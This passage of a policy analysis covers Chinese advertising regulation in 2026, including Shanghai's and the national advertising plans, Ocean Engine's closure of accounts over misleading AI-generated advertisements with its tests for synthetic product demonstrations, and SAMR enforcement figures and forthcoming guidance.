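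The Opinions had more influence on the wording. The Shanghai regulator repeated their sentences on cross-border payments and low-carbon technology, and listed big data, blockchain, the internet of things and AI in the same order. It also copied part of paragraph 6 almost exactly, but left out the high-quality datasets on users' behaviour. Its drafters may have seen the conflict with privacy law, or may have had no dataset to offer.

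The Shanghai regulator sets these goals for 2028:

| Goal | Target |
|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | More than 480 billion yuan |
| Companies with revenue of at least 10 billion yuan | 6 |
| Companies with revenue of at least 100 million yuan | 350 |
| Specialised advertising agents | 50 |
| Internationally competitive local advertising groups | 2 to 3 |

The revenue target of 480 billion yuan is modest. Starting from 410.8 billion in 2025, Shanghai would reach it with growth of 5.3% a year, less than half the 12.8% that the regulator reported for 2025. If national advertising revenue grew by 10% a year, the national target, and Shanghai only just reached its own target, the city's share would fall from 20% to under 18%. Shanghai's officials may have chosen a number they were confident of reaching. The goals for large companies are harder to judge because the plan does not give the current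 numbers.

The plan's only numerical goal for AI is 50 advertising agents. It does not define an advertising agent, so the count could include anything from a system that runs whole campaigns to a chatbot that writes slogans. Funding will probably limit how many ambitious agents the city can support. Under the 2025 measures, a company can receive up to 12 million yuan for an agent. Fifty grants of that size would cost 600 million yuan. Over three years, that is 200 million a year, about twice what the city's advertising fund awarded to all its projects in 2025.

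The Shanghai regulator plans a shared "AI + advertising" service platform for small companies and a base where they can test AI tools before using them commercially. These could help small companies more than the agents, since such companies often cannot afford to find out by trial and error which tools work. The regulator also wants local universities to offer courses that combine AI and advertising, and plans a vocational assessment in making advertisements with AI.

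Shanghai goes further than the Opinions on new places to advertise, with a list that includes AI chatbots, search engines that generate answers, AI agents on people's devices and the screens in cars. For example, a seller might pay to have its kettle recommended when someone asks a chatbot for a quiet one. The chatbot's operator would probably have to mark the recommendation as an advertisement, but it is less clear how to do that when one sentence mixes paid and unpaid advice. The regulator supports trials in a special zone to work out how some of these formats can comply with the law.

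The plan contains no new sums of money. The Shanghai regulator promises to improve four existing funds, promote the bank loans already available to digital advertising companies and make compute for advertising models more affordable. A company still has to look at the grants announced in 2025 to find out how much of its AI costs it could recover.

The section on supervision is equally general. The regulator will continue to develop an AI agent to monitor advertisements and will vary its supervision according to each company's record. It also encourages companies and associations to write standards for advertisements made with generative AI.

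### The national plan for 2026 to 2030

SAMR announced the national advertising plan on 20 October. It had begun collecting suggestions for the plan in May 2025, so the plan did not depend on the Opinions. CCTV reports that the drafters based it on the country's general five-year plan. An Economic Information Daily reporter connects it with the Opinions and cites unnamed people in the industry who see it as a continuation of earlier policy.

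Seven agencies issued the plan, but only three of them, SAMR, the CAC and the National Radio and Television Administration, also signed the Opinions. The other four were the ministries of culture and tourism, education, public security and commerce. The National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Data Administration did not sign the plan. That is a bad sign for the parts of the Opinions on compute and shared datasets, because these agencies know most about both. The Ministry of Public Security's signature may help enforcement, since Xinhua reports that the agencies want a closer link between administrative penalties and criminal prosecution.

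According to Economic Information Daily, the seven agencies encourage the industry to develop AI agents and lightweight versions of large models. The provision on lightweight models would suit a ten-person firm like the one in Zhengzhou better than most of the Opinions' other AI provisions, because these models can run on cheaper hardware. The agencies also want about ten internationally competitive advertising companies by 2030.

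The agencies plan to regulate the development of AI-generated advertising and supervise platforms' data, algorithms, traffic and rules more closely. The Opinions describe platforms' responsibility for advertisements only in general terms. Closer supervision of algorithms could affect platforms much more, since it could extend to their ranking and bidding software. But platforms would face new duties only if a regulator wrote them into binding rules.

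The growth target is about 10% a year, which would take the industry from 2.05 trillion yuan in 2025 to about 3.3 trillion in 2030. That rate is well below the 16.8% average for 2020 to 2025, but may still be hard to reach. Cover News reports that revenue at the top advertising businesses grew by 8.5% in the first nine months of 2026, although it grew by 17.1% in the first quarter. If the three quarters were about equal in size, growth in the second and third quarters averaged about 4%.

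SAMR's amounts again do not quite match its growth rate. It reported 1.388 trillion yuan for the same months of 2025. Growth of 8.5% would bring that to 1.51 trillion, but the new figure is over 1.6 trillion, probably because the group of companies in the survey changed. The Opinions had hardly had time to affect revenue, so the slowdown is not evidence against them. Xinhua's account of the plan mentions weak domestic demand as a problem for small advertising companies, and cheaper AI tools do little to help a firm whose clients are cutting their budgets.

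### Ocean Engine closes 50,000 accounts

Ocean Engine (巨量引擎), ByteDance's platform for selling advertising on Douyin and its other Chinese apps, announced around 1 September that it had closed more than 50,000 accounts over illegal AI marketing. Qianlong, a Beijing news site, reported the announcement, mentioning the Advertising Law and the 2023 Measures but not the Opinions. In its spring campaign, SAMR had already told platforms to intercept illegal AI-made advertisements. That campaign is a more likely reason for the closures than the Opinions, though Ocean Engine may not have needed an outside reason.

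Ocean Engine described three kinds of breach. Some sellers faked what a product can do, showing a medicinal plaster that made toxins gush out of the skin or a mattress that withstood artillery fire. Others promoted bad values through invented stories, such as a family quarrel with the message that cheap goods are for poor people. The rest used violent or vulgar material to attract clicks.

The platform also published three tests for product effects made with AI:

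- An advertisement may not use AI to show an effect that defies physics or greatly exaggerates what the product can do.
- AI may improve the picture or build the setting if the effect shown is true to the product and to physics.
- An advertisement with a clear notice such as "AI-generated" or "demonstration, for reference only" may run if it does not mislead people about the real effect.

Suppose a company sells a kitchen knife that an ordinary cook can use to cut tomato slices 2 millimetres thick. It submits three versions of an advertisement:

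| Version | What AI made | Slices shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The whole demonstration | Thin enough to read a newspaper through | Banned |
| B | A sunlit kitchen behind real footage of the knife | 2 mm | Passes |
| C | The whole demonstration, with a clear notice | 2 mm | May run |

Version A resembles one of Ocean Engine's own examples, a kitchen tool that supposedly cut slices as thin as a cicada's wing. Adding the notice from version C would not make it acceptable, because viewers would still get a false idea of how well the knife cuts. Without its notice, version C would not clearly pass either of the two permissive tests, even though the slices are accurate. The national labelling rules would very likely require an AI label on version C anyway. Version B may also need a label, because its realistic background is synthetic.

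The tests are less clear on before-and-after comparisons. Ocean Engine lists comparisons made with AI among its examples of banned effects, but it may mean only false ones. A careful seller would film both the old knife and the new one rather than generate the comparison with AI.

The tests should work well against absurd claims, since a reviewer needs no information about a mattress to know that it cannot stop a shell. But suppose version C shows a knife cutting slices 1 millimetre thick. A good knife can do this, so the video does not defy physics, and the reviewer cannot tell from it that the advertised knife can't. Ocean Engine could ask sellers for unedited footage of the real product, which an honest seller could easily provide. Qianlong does not report any such requirement.

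Passing the tests also does not protect a seller legally, because a market regulator can still decide that the advertisement misleads buyers. A "for reference only" notice could attract regulators' attention if it is hard to read, since SAMR has a separate campaign against misleading small print.

The number of closed accounts is hard to interpret. One seller can hold dozens of accounts, so 50,000 accounts could belong to 50,000 sellers or to a few thousand. Ocean Engine did not say when it started counting, how many people had seen the advertisements, how many sellers had returned under other names or how many accounts it had closed by mistake. A high count can mean the platform got better at finding fakes or that there were more to find. A better measure would be the share of all advertising views that went to illegal AI-made advertisements before and after the closures.

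### The results of the six-month campaign

SAMR's six-task campaign against illegal internet advertising was due to end in late October. On 10 November, SAMR reported 22,800 cases of illegal internet advertising from January to September, with more than 100 million yuan in fines and forfeited income. Cover News's report on the announcement gives no separate total for the campaign or for AI-generated advertising.

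The nine-month figure still allows a better comparison than the earlier ones, because SAMR had published a count for the same months of 2025, which was 22,185 online cases with penalties of 111 million yuan. Online cases rose by only about 3%, although the campaign had been running for more than five of the nine months. There is no sign that penalties rose.

This does not show that the campaign failed. Inspectors may have spent more time on harder cases, such as a network of rented accounts, and less on advertisers who forgot to include a warning. Some sellers may have stopped breaking the law because they expected inspections, and many cases that began in the summer were probably still open at the end of September. But the figures offer little evidence that regulators caught many more illegal online advertisements than the year before.

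Regulators dealt with 33,754 online and offline advertising cases in the first nine months of 2026 and collected 165 million yuan in penalties, according to China National Radio. Subtracting the half-year figures leaves about 13,500 cases and 60 million yuan for July to September. This is about 4,500 cases a month, compared with 3,000 a month from January to May. SAMR's 2026 campaign on outdoor advertising may explain part of the increase. The average penalty from July to September was about 4,500 yuan, so most cases were still minor.

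SAMR published seven typical cases on 13 October, all concerning the moral or political message of an advertisement. Only one published description mentions AI, in the case of the Quzhou bar that used an AI-generated picture of a nurse. The largest fine, in September, was for a laundry-disinfectant video with a line that SAMR described as objectifying women. Shanghai's regulators fined the advertiser 800,000 yuan and took 265,000 yuan in fines and forfeited income from the company that helped make the video. An agency that produces videos with AI faces the same risk and will have more videos to check.

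SAMR also reported that under its guidance the main platforms had blocked or removed 175,000 pieces of advertising material with this kind of content. It did not say how much of this was AI-generated.

### Guides and rules still on the way

Shanghai was quicker than SAMR to publish new guidance that mentions AI. In late July, the city's regulator issued a guide to the content of outdoor advertisements, which Yicai summarised on 29 July. Under the guide, advertisers must label AI-generated content as national rules require, and may not use AI to copy a person's face or voice without permission. If an invented person or virtual figure recommends a product, the advertisement must carry a prominent notice. The guide seems to create few new duties, but it makes clear to billboard owners that the rules apply to them too.

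At the 10 November event in Beijing, Liu Hui, an inspector in SAMR's advertising department, said that existing rules were becoming less suited to new kinds of advertising. Liu named AI as one reason, because it speeds up production and lets platforms show different advertisements to different people. That makes inspection harder, because an inspector who checks a hundred versions out of a million learns little about the rest.

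SAMR is responding by revising its rules faster and writing short compliance and enforcement guides. Liu named three guides that SAMR was drafting: on outdoor advertising, avoiding vulgar advertisements, and enforcement in livestream selling. None is specifically about AI, although the livestream guide could cover synthetic hosts. SAMR had issued several other guides by June, including two on medical advertising, but it does not seem to have issued one devoted to AI-generated advertising by early December.

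An AI guide would be most useful if it settled ordinary cases. A health-food company needs to know whether changing an ad's background creates a new version that requires approval. A knife seller needs to know whether a synthetic demonstration is acceptable if the result it shows is accurate. Ocean Engine has answered the second question for its own platform, but other platforms could answer it differently.

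The first question may stay open until SAMR issues its revised rules on advertisements for medicines, medical devices and health food. Liu gave their new title as "advertising management measures", which drops the words "review" and "interim" from the current title. The change suggests that SAMR wants permanent rules that cover more than approval before publication.

Liu also mentioned a revision of the Advertising Management Regulations, which the State Council issues. They rank above SAMR's own measures, so they could contain stronger duties and penalties for AI-generated advertising. Liu gave no date for any of the revisions and did not say whether AI would have its own provisions. In the meantime, SAMR plans to make supervision of AI-generated and livestream advertising routine and have higher-level offices take over large or complicated cases.
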